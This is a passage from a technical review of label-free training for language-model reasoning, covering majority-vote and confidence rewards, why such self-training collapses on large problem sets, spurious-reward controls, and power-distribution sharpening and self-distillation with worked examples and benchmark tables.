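| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
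| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned almost as well as a copy trained on the true answers to the same test questions.

Some of this gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9 per cent on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 36.3 per cent on the middle level, so something other than mathematical ability was probably lowering its score on the easiest problems. Its answers to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it scored 71.2 per cent with answers averaging 624 tokens.

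Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when the majority answer is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37 per cent of the problems at the start of training, yet 92 per cent of the rewards matched those from a true answer key. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. But the 92 per cent figure overstates the quality of the training signal, because when the vote is wrong, every answer with a positive weight is wrong, and GRPO gives those answers as much total weight as the ones with negative weights.

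Voting also gives no reward to a correct answer in the minority, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) replace the vote with a graded measure of agreement, which can sometimes recover such an answer. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, their method improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain voting.

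### Confidence in place of a vote

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards need only the model's token probabilities. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, test four of them against majority voting. With p for the model's probabilities at one position, two of the rewards are

negative entropy = average over positions of Σ p_j log p_j

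self-certainty = average over positions of KL(uniform‖p)

With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give a negative entropy of −0.90 and a self-certainty of 0.24. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 give −0.38 and 1.08. Both rewards rise as the distribution becomes more peaked, whichever token the peak is on. The other two use only the tokens that the model actually wrote: the probability of the whole answer, and its log-probability divided by its length. (Without that division, the log-probability has the power distribution as its optimum.)

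### What repeated voting converges to

Let m be the total probability of all answers that agree with the majority. The reward-tilted optimum multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. Here the return is 1 for the majority and 0 for everything else, so

m_new = m e^(1/β) / ( m e^(1/β) + 1 − m )

and therefore

m_new / (1 − m_new) = e^(1/β) · m / (1 − m)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same constant. If every round starts from the model that the previous one produced, and the majority stays the same, these factors accumulate. With β = 1 and a majority that starts at 40 per cent:

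| Rounds | Probability of the majority answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

He and colleagues prove that m converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update covers at least a fixed share s of the distance to that round's optimum. Without a fixed minimum share, the steps could shrink so quickly that m stops short of 1. When m is near 1, each round multiplies the remaining probability 1 − m by at most about 1 − s(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1, this factor is 0.37 for full steps (s = 1) and 0.94 for s = 0.1.

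The limit is the starting model restricted to solutions that reach its initial majority answer. Rejection sampling has the same target when a majority vote replaces the checker. Ordinary gradient steps, though, again tend to favour whichever of these solutions is already more common.

To check the assumptions, the team trained on four MATH-500 problems one at a time, with 1,024 answers per vote. The majority answer's share rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to more than 98 per cent within 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. Their main experiments use only eight answers per vote, so an answer with a probability of 15 per cent appears about once per vote, and the label can easily change early in training.

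The derivation also shows why a KL penalty may not help. A penalty tied permanently to the original model would stop the example above at 0.64. But when He and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.005, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

They sketch a similar argument for rewards that increase with the model's own probability of an answer. Self-certainty needs a separate argument, because an improbable answer can also contain positions where the model is very confident.

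Taken literally, the theorem predicts that every problem converges to its initial majority answer. The final accuracy would then be the share of problems on which that majority was right, which for these models is usually higher than the accuracy of single answers before training. Actual results can be much better or worse than this. In one comparison on competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 per cent with a vote over 1,024 answers, but after training on its own votes, its single answers averaged 68.1 per cent. Long runs on many problems end far below the starting accuracy. Both outcomes require updates on one problem to change the answers to others.

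### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For a while, rewarding agreement with the majority vote matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition benchmarks. Accuracy then fell, while the share of answers that agreed with the vote kept rising.

Changing the settings affected when the model collapsed but did not prevent it. With 32 answers per vote, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the model's favourite answer more reliably, but it also makes the model converge on that answer faster. Even when the team combined the most stable settings they had found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

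The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | Rewards final answers, not particular wording |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Pushes less hard than rewarding probability directly |
| Probability of the answer | Very short answers | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Negative entropy | Repetition | Repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average |
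| Average log-probability | Repetition | Same |

He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. The preference changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The result depended mainly on whether the answer with the highest reward was usually correct.

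Training on one problem also affected others. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and trained on each alone. Two problems outside this set went from wrong to right in every run. The model became more confident in general, which helped on problems where its most confident answer was correct.

### Why more problems make it worse

Stability depended strongly on the size of the training set. With 128 problems or fewer, majority voting stayed stable for 600 steps. With 512 or more, the vote reward rose while accuracy fell. This is odd, because the number of problems should not matter if each one simply converges to its own majority answer.

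Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a small model. Each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the logit of plus on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain format or number.

With three answers per vote and no baseline, the average push on a logit takes one line to derive. Let plus have probability p. A sampled plus wins the vote unless both other answers are minus, so its average return is 1 − (1 − p)². For a sampled minus it is 1 − p². The policy gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference:

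F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This pushes each problem towards the answer it already favours. Now let half the problems favour plus and half favour minus, equally strongly. Their pushes on v cancel. Then suppose that chance raises every logit by 0.1:

| Probability of the favoured answer before the shift | Push from problems favouring plus | Push from problems favouring minus | Average push on v, before scaling by λ |
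|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | +0.067 | −0.047 | +0.010 |
| 0.88 | +0.076 | −0.084 | −0.004 |

Undecided problems amplify the accident and confident ones resist it. The boundary is at a probability of about 0.79.

Meanwhile, the model also becomes more confident on each problem separately. With N problems, each u_i gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v gets the signal from all of them. With a larger training set, the model therefore stays undecided on each problem for longer, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. By the time the model is confident on the individual problems, the shared bias has grown by a factor of exp(λ²NG), where G is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible push to the initial push.

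In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²NG exceeded about 2.6, at which point the bias had grown about thirteenfold. If λ is 0.1 and the favoured answers start at 0.62, G is about 0.51, so the threshold should be about 510 problems. In the simulation it was 536. The language-model experiment used a similar number of problems, 512, but this is a coincidence, since λ was chosen freely. Well above the threshold, every problem ended up with the same answer. The vote reward went to 1 and accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance.

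The theory allows for exceptions. When every problem started above the 0.79 boundary, the model changed none of its answers, even with 16,384 problems. There is also a second kind of sharing, in which becoming surer of one answer makes the model surer of its different answers to other problems. This moves problems out of the undecided range sooner, and with enough of it, no number of problems causes a collapse.

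Ding then trained small Transformers to judge whether three digits have a larger sum than three others. In one version, swapping the two groups of digits always reversed the model's answer, so it could not shift all its answers in the same direction. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs, but in 335 of 336 after Ding added a strong shared bias.

Predictions for ordinary networks were much less reliable. One network predicted to be stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Over all conditions, the best prediction based on the initial network was right 71 per cent of the time, slightly less often than always predicting collapse, which would have been right 73 per cent of the time. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer everywhere, but the network then settled on an arbitrary balanced rule, and its accuracy was still at chance.

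Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the theory plausibly explains the data-size effect but can't yet be used to calculate a safe number of problems. It does offer a reason, which the convergence theorem does not, why a model's answers to problems with different majority answers can all drift to the same one.

### The reward is at fault, not the signs

These methods use GRPO, which gives some answers negative weights, but in Ding's model the collapse does not depend on those weights. With three answers per vote, subtracting the group mean multiplies the average push F by 2/3, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation brings the factor to √2. A constant factor changes the speed of training but not which process dominates. The simulated thresholds were 536 problems for REINFORCE, which had no negative weights, and 548 for GRPO.

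The language-model experiments support the same conclusion. He and colleagues' comparison run on true answers used the same algorithm and the same kind of signed advantages, but did not collapse this way. The most stable voting runs still collapsed, even though they used each batch for only one update, which should largely prevent the runaway that negative weights cause.

When a mismatch between the generating and training programs destabilised REINFORCE, the training reward fell together with accuracy. Here the reward keeps rising towards its maximum while accuracy falls. A model that always gives the same answer reaches that maximum, which is 1, so the objective has an upper bound and the problem is that training is optimising the wrong thing.

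Training on stale answers can still make the problem worse. When He and colleagues split each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. In a more extreme test, they fixed the votes once and made 1,024 updates on the same batch of answers. The vote reward reached 1, while accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. Sharpening alone would have left the model right wherever its initial majority was right, so something else must have contributed, quite possibly the reuse of old answers with signed weights.

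### Rewards that contain no information

The early gains are also weaker evidence than they look. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five different returns. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4 per cent:

| An answer gets a return of 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the starting model's majority vote | 27.1 |
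| It matches a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

A model should learn nothing systematic from rewards assigned by coin toss. These rewards do not depend on the answers, so the average policy gradient on fresh samples is zero, by the same proof that shows a baseline does not change the average gradient.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Once a token's probability rises past the upper clipping limit, GRPO ignores positive advantages but still applies negative ones. A token that is already very likely can never rise that far, so even random advantages hold unlikely tokens down more than likely ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. This model tended to write its reasoning as Python code, without running it. The share of such answers rose from 65 to over 90 per cent during training. Before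 training, they were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for other answers.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds models that are strong on some tasks without any sign of contamination, and suggests that this strength is what matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and its successful runs reached about the same accuracy however strong the clipping was. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question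 as open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

Whatever the mechanism, most of voting's 27-point gain on MATH-500 is not evidence that the votes carried useful information, because rewards assigned by coin toss came within 6 points of it. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards based on the true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

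Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on other model families and often found no gain, even though Zuo and colleagues had reported an average gain of 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least outperform better prompting, which requires no training. A convincing test of any label-free reward would therefore include a random-reward control, a model from outside the Qwen family and a benchmark newer than the model.

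### Small training sets and outside checks

These rewards suit test-time training because test sets are small, and accuracy is less likely to collapse when the model trains on few problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, without their answers. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024, while in the run on 17,000 problems it rose and then fell, as usual. Training on fewer problems also changed the model less. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

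They then chose 32 problems where the initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all of them, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved and the model did not collapse. The improvement therefore cannot have come from learning correct answers to the training problems, which fits the findings on spurious rewards.

Models that take longer to collapse when trained on majority-vote rewards tend to gain more from later training on true answers, so the time to collapse can help predict that gain. Across seven models, collapse took between 14 and 195 steps, and measuring it used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would have needed.

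None of the internal rewards removes the basic difficulty for larger training sets. Sampling more answers gives a better estimate of which answer the model gives most often, but it doesn't show whether that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that some errors in the vote cannot, in general, be found or corrected without outside supervision. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists checking answers with external tools among the remedies researchers have tried.

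Some tasks allow such a check without an answer key, because a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. A program can run code against tests, a proof checker can verify a proof, and a few numerical evaluations can expose a wrong integral. The return here again comes from outside the model, so greater confidence in a wrong answer does not raise it.

He and colleagues tried an intermediate case with Countdown puzzles. The model wrote a solution and then, given a separate prompt, judged whether the arithmetic was right. Around step 200 its verdicts became less accurate, as training began to favour solutions that the model wrongly judged correct. Their accuracy later recovered, and the true solve rate kept rising the whole time. For Qwen3-1.7B, which had already learned to follow instructions, the solve rate rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. The base version of the same model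 improved with only one of the two judging prompts, so this kind of check works only if the model can already carry it out reliably.

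## Without correctness labels: fitting a sharpened copy of the model

When a model trains on its own votes or confidence, the target changes as the model does. Training it toward a sharpened version of a frozen copy of the starting model keeps the target fixed. The sharpened version gives the copy's likely answers even more probability.

According to *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), growing evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on reasoning it was already likely to produce. If so, sharpening the model might achieve much of the same effect without correctness labels.

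### Raising complete answers to a power

The power distribution raises the starting model's probability of every complete answer to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to one:

π_α(y) = π₀(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y)^α

If one answer is twice as likely as another under π₀, it is 2^α times as likely under π_α, or 16 times for α = 4. The experiments below mostly use α = 4, though *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests values of α up to 16.

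Sharpening helps when the correct answer is the model's most probable answer but the model still usually gives a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven different wrong answers have 0.1 each. The power distribution raises the correct answer's probability to 0.56 at α = 2 and 0.92 at α = 4. If the answer with probability 0.3 had been wrong, sharpening would have raised its probability by the same amount.

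An "answer" here is a complete text, including the reasoning, so the power distribution can favour a different final result from a majority vote. Suppose ten texts with probability 0.06 each end in 12, and two texts with probability 0.2 each end in 7. A majority vote over many samples picks 12, which has 60 per cent of the probability. At α = 4, a text drawn from the power distribution ends in 7 about 96 per cent of the time.

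### Why a lower temperature does something else

Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 also sharpens a model. It raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales at every position, whereas the power distribution rescales once, over complete answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-token answers built from a vocabulary of two tokens, *a* and *b*. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b* both tokens are equally likely.

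| Answer | Model | Power distribution, α = 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Total starting with b | 0.40 | 0.213 | 0.308 |

At the first token, temperature sampling compares 0.6 with 0.4 and ignores what comes next. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token v is proportional to

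p(v)^α · Σ (probability of each continuation after v)^α

For a, this is 0.36 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.295, and for b it is 0.16 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.080. The second factor is large when a few continuations have most of the probability. Temperature sampling omits this factor. Tomihari and Sato prove that the odds of any two tokens differ between the two methods by exactly the ratio of their second factors, here 0.82/0.50 = 1.64.

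The second factor can reverse the model's first choice. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model starts by guessing 60 per cent of the time and by planning 40 per cent of the time. A temperature of 1/4 cuts planning to 16 per cent. But if planning always leads to the same text, while guessing leads to four equally likely texts, the power distribution with α = 4 starts by planning 93 per cent of the time.

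Computing the second factor exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. A single pass through the model is therefore not enough to compute the next-token probabilities of the power distribution, although it is enough for those at a lower temperature.

### One target for a reward method and a supervised method

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the reward-tilted distribution as its optimum, which is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β). If the return is the starting model's own log-probability, R(y) = log π₀(y), this becomes

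π₀(y) · exp( log π₀(y)/β ) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which, after rescaling, is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A penalty of β = 1 gives α = 2, and β = 1/3 gives α = 4.

A policy-gradient method, which may use signed weights, can therefore approach π_α by using the frozen model's log-probability as the reward for the trained model's answers. A supervised method can approach π_α with positive weights by fitting samples drawn from it. The two methods share the same signal and target, so the sign of the weights here depends on the training method.

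The log-probabilities have to come from the frozen model. If each round instead sharpened the previous round's model, the exponents would multiply. With α = 4, three rounds that each fit their target exactly would give an exponent of 64, and the model would produce nearly the same text every time.

### How much sampling does sharpening need?

Training on its own output cannot give a model information it lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the benefit of sharpening is computational. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Sharpening does this search during training, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for every question.

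A model is called (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the starting model's most likely answer a probability of at least 1 − δ. If several answers tie for most likely, their combined probability must be at least 1 − δ.

When there is a single most likely answer, raising its probability above one half is enough to ensure that always choosing the most likely next token produces that answer. A complete answer can't be more probable than any of its tokens given the text before it, so each token in that answer must also have a probability above one half, which makes it the most likely next token.

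The amount of sampling depends on how often the starting model already gives its favourite answer y*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1/π₀(y*)

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C/ε², up to logarithmic factors. C can be very large. If the favourite answer has 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, its probability is 0.0066 and C is about 150. If each token has probability 0.9, C is nearly 10²³. A weaker definition, which also accepts answers nearly as likely as the favourite, needs much less coverage.

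The supervised method fine-tunes on best-of-N answers, using the model's log-probability as the return. For a fixed δ, it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

They also analyse reinforcement learning with the same return, which has more trouble than best-of-N with near ties. Suppose the two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29. Best-of-N always picks the first if it has sampled both. The power distribution with α = 4 splits their combined probability 53 to 47, and α would have to be about 65 to give the first answer 90 per cent of it. However, reinforcement learning can explore answers that the starting model rarely writes. For one simple class of models, this can exponentially reduce the number of samples needed. Nobody has shown that large neural networks have the structure this result requires.

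In experiments with 50 samples per prompt, the supervised method beat the original model's greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The relative gains in accuracy for Phi-3.5-Mini were 19 per cent on MATH, 12 per cent on logic questions and 2 per cent on grade-school mathematics, and the gain for Mistral-7B on MATH was 9 per cent. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose model and task combinations where selecting by likelihood had already worked well, and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

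Selecting the most likely answer without training sometimes lowered accuracy. This happened when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be useful, and when selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the power distribution has the same bias towards short answers.

### Power self-distillation

Drawing exact samples from the power distribution is impractical, but a sampler can approximate it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly revises a draft. The sampler picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and then decides whether to keep the new version. If the model writes the new ending at temperature 1, the probability of keeping it is

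min( 1, (π₀(new)/π₀(old))^(α−1) )

With α = 4, the sampler always keeps a more likely version, and it keeps a version half as likely with probability 1/8. Without any training, the sampler reached about the same accuracy as reinforcement learning.

The drawback is that each question requires many rewrites. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that much of this computation is wasted, because the sampler chooses positions uniformly while the power distribution differs from the model mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens.

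Power self-distillation, from Tomihari and Sato, pays this cost once, before training. They ran Karan and Du's sampler with α = 4 on 500 MATH training problems, stored the answers, and fine-tuned a small adapter on them with the ordinary supervised loss. Every stored answer has weight 1, because the sampler has already favoured the likely ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 was, in per cent:

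| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| After power self-distillation | 64.3 | 72.2 | – |

At temperature 1/4, the trained model did about as well as power sampling while writing each answer only once. At temperature 1, it did worse than the original model at temperature 1/4, even though the original needs no extra training. The only gain that a lower temperature cannot explain is therefore the trained model's 3.9-point lead over the original when both run at temperature 1/4.

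The trained model also beat the original in the other model and dataset combinations that Tomihari and Sato tried, all with models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. As a control, they applied power sampling to a network with random parameters. Its average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero. Sharpening improves accuracy only if the model's probabilities are already related to correctness.

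### On-policy power distillation

The stored answers in power self-distillation come from the original model, so training becomes more off-policy as the student changes. In on-policy power distillation, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues have the student write the answers, while a frozen teacher, usually a copy of the starting student, scores them. Each training step with α = 4 works like this:

1. The student writes 16 candidate answers to each of two prompts, at temperature 1/4 and in blocks of 64 tokens.
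2. After each block, the teacher computes the probabilities of all the new tokens in one pass.
3. The program updates each candidate's importance weight and, if the weights become too uneven, drops weak partial answers and copies strong ones.
4. It calculates a separate set of training weights and normalises them to sum to one across the 16 candidates.
5. A gradient step raises each candidate's log-probability in proportion to its training weight.

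The two-token example shows what the weights add. At the start of training, the student and the teacher are identical. With α = 2, the student writes at temperature 1/2, so 31 per cent of its answers start with b. An answer's importance weight is its squared teacher probability divided by its probability at temperature 1/2:

| Answer | Teacher's probability, squared | Probability at temperature 1/2 | Importance weight |
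|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.292 | 0.684 | 0.43 |
| ab | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.43 |
| ba or bb | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.26 |

In a batch with one answer starting with a and one starting with b, the normalised weights are 0.62 and 0.38. In large batches, the weights reduce the share of answers starting with b from 31 to 21 per cent, which matches the power distribution. The answers aa and ab have the same weight because the teacher was equally confident along both. At this stage, the weights therefore depend on how confident the teacher was along each answer, not on which tokens the student drew.

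The training weights in step 4 differ slightly from these, because the method minimises a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL divergence, with order b = 0.7. Forward KL is the case b = 1. Writing π for the student, the divergence is

D = log S / (b − 1), where S = Σ π_α(y)^b π(y)^(1−b)

Differentiating S gives (1 − b) Σ π_α^b π^(1−b) ∇log π. Dividing by (b − 1)S leaves

∇D = −Σ m(y) ∇log π(y), where m(y) = π_α(y)^b π(y)^(1−b) / S

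Each step is therefore still a weighted likelihood update, with m as its target. With α = 4, m is proportional to the teacher's probability to the power 2.8 times the student's probability to the power 0.3, which is a compromise between the power distribution and the current student. Once the student matches π_α, m also equals π_α and the average update is zero, so the end point is the same as for forward KL.

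An optional second loss term, the anchor, is λ times the forward KL from the teacher at temperature 1/α to the student at each position. It discourages the student from giving very low probability to tokens that are still likely under the teacher. But low-temperature sampling from the teacher minimises the anchor by itself, so the anchor also pulls the student away from the power distribution. At the models' default sampling settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 73.3 per cent on MATH-500 without the anchor and 64.0 with λ = 1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher with the anchor, at 52.5 per cent compared with 47.8 without it.

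Training moved the student only part of the way to its target. The team estimated the exponent that best relates the student's token probabilities after training to its initial ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and α = 4, this exponent was 2.0 without the anchor and 1.2 with λ = 1. Ordinary on-policy distillation, which uses only the anchor term, gave 1.1.

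Accuracy still improved substantially. At temperature 1/4, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 70.1 to 78.5 per cent on MATH-500 and from 76.1 to 91.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Two more training runs scored 79.5 and 81.3 per cent on MATH-500. On 250 of the MATH-500 problems, taking a single answer from the trained model gave 94 per cent of the accuracy gain that the untrained model got from a sampler with 16 candidates.

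Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves with coin-toss rewards, so results from other model families matter. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the gain of 3.3 points on MATH-500 is only slightly larger than the standard error of 2.9. The clearest evidence comes from a DeepSeek mathematics model already trained with reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature did not improve its MATH-500 score, but power distillation raised it from 47.1 to 51.5, a gain of 4.4 points (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 7.9).

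### The comparison with GRPO

The same team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and with power distillation. Each run took 300 steps and generated 9,600 answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Only GRPO used an answer key. The table adds two of the team's other measurements, which help to interpret the result. Accuracy is in per cent, and AIME combines the 2024 and 2025 exams.

| Training | Sampling temperature | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME |
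|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.50 | 78.00 | 7.08 |
| GRPO | 1 | 74.50 | 91.13 | 8.75 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 1 | 75.00 | 93.00 | – |
| On-policy power distillation | 1 | 78.25 | 95.13 | 14.17 |
| None | 1/4 | 78.50 | 93.75 | – |
| On-policy power distillation | 1/4 | 81.00 | 94.88 | – |

Power distillation beat GRPO by 3.75, 4.00 and 5.42 points. Each margin is between one and two standard errors, so none is conclusive alone, but all three favor power distillation.

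One likely reason is that 234 of GRPO's 600 groups (39 per cent) contained only correct or only wrong answers and so gave no gradient. If all the problems had been equally hard, the mean reward during training suggests that fewer than 2 per cent of groups would have been uniform, so most of these groups came from problems that were much too easy or much too hard. Microsoft AI's method of first screening prompts with a few answers would have avoided some of them.

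Power distillation had a gradient on every prompt, but that isn't always an advantage. If all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong, the weights are still positive and sum to one, so the update makes wrong answers more likely.

The comparison cannot show that positive weights are better than signed ones. GRPO takes its signal from an answer key, uses signed weights, and raises the solve rate. The other method takes its signal from a teacher's probabilities, uses only positive weights, and fits a power distribution. It also drops and copies partial answers as the student writes them. Any of these differences could explain the result. Replacing the teacher's scores with a checker's verdicts, while keeping everything else the same, would test the effect of the signal separately.

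Much of power distillation's gain over GRPO at temperature 1 may come from training the model to behave as if sampled at a low temperature. The untrained model scores 78.50 on MATH-500 at temperature 1/4, slightly above the power-distilled model at temperature 1. Ordinary on-policy distillation, which teaches the student to imitate a low-temperature copy of itself, matches GRPO. At temperature 1/4, power distillation improves on the untrained model by only 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on GSM8K, both within one standard error. The team reports no score for GRPO at that temperature, which would be the fairest comparison.

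The AIME result is harder to dismiss, although it comes from only 60 problems. Power distillation raised the share solved in at least one of four attempts from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, a difference of six problems, while GRPO left it unchanged.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that their method complements GRPO rather than replacing it. Power distillation raised the scores of a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.0 to 73.3 per cent on MATH-500 and from 71.0 to 79.4 per cent on GSM8K. Without GRPO training first, the model reached 73.3 and 86.5 per cent after power distillation, so the GRPO training brought no benefit on these two benchmarks. AIME accuracy was 12.9 per cent with the two methods combined and 10.8 per cent with either alone, a difference of five answers out of 240.

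### Can the teacher recognise a correct answer?

If the teacher's scores identified correct answers, the correct candidates in a batch should get a larger share of the weight than their share of the batch. The team checked this in eleven tests with three models. With the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, 78.9 per cent of the sampler's finished candidates were correct, and they had 78.8 per cent of the weight. The two figures differed by at most half a percentage point in every test.

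So the sampler's entire gain came from dropping weak candidates before they were finished. The weights on completed answers were no better than chance at separating right from wrong. This suggests that the student learns mainly from which partial answers survive and from the low sampling temperature.

Other experiments have found that ranking complete answers by model probability helps, so the team goes too far in concluding that it should not be expected to. Tomihari and Sato chose the answer with the highest average log-probability from samples generated with four random seeds. With the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.8 to 68.0 per cent at temperature 1, and from 68.3 to 75.6 per cent at temperature 1/4. Huang and colleagues also found that correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones in every combination of model and task they examined.

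The results are compatible because the tests measured different things. An importance weight depends on both the teacher's and the student's probability of writing the answer, so it can be uninformative even when the teacher's probability is useful. The sampler had also removed the candidates with the lowest weights, which left less difference to detect.

### Training on everything the model writes

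Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, use no weights. In Simple Self-Distillation, the model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and is then fine-tuned on those solutions in the ordinary way. The researchers remove only empty answers and one-line stubs, and they don't run the code.

The effect of fine-tuning a model on its own unlabelled answers has to come from changing how the model samples. If it samples at temperature 1 and every answer has the same weight, the average update is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. Zhang and colleagues change the temperature, often to a value above 1, and exclude unlikely tokens. They then fine-tune the model to reproduce the resulting distribution.

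Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose for all six models they tested. The table shows five of them, in per cent:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 |

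For the Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1, so training did not reduce the variety of their solutions, whereas plain sharpening would tend to reduce it.

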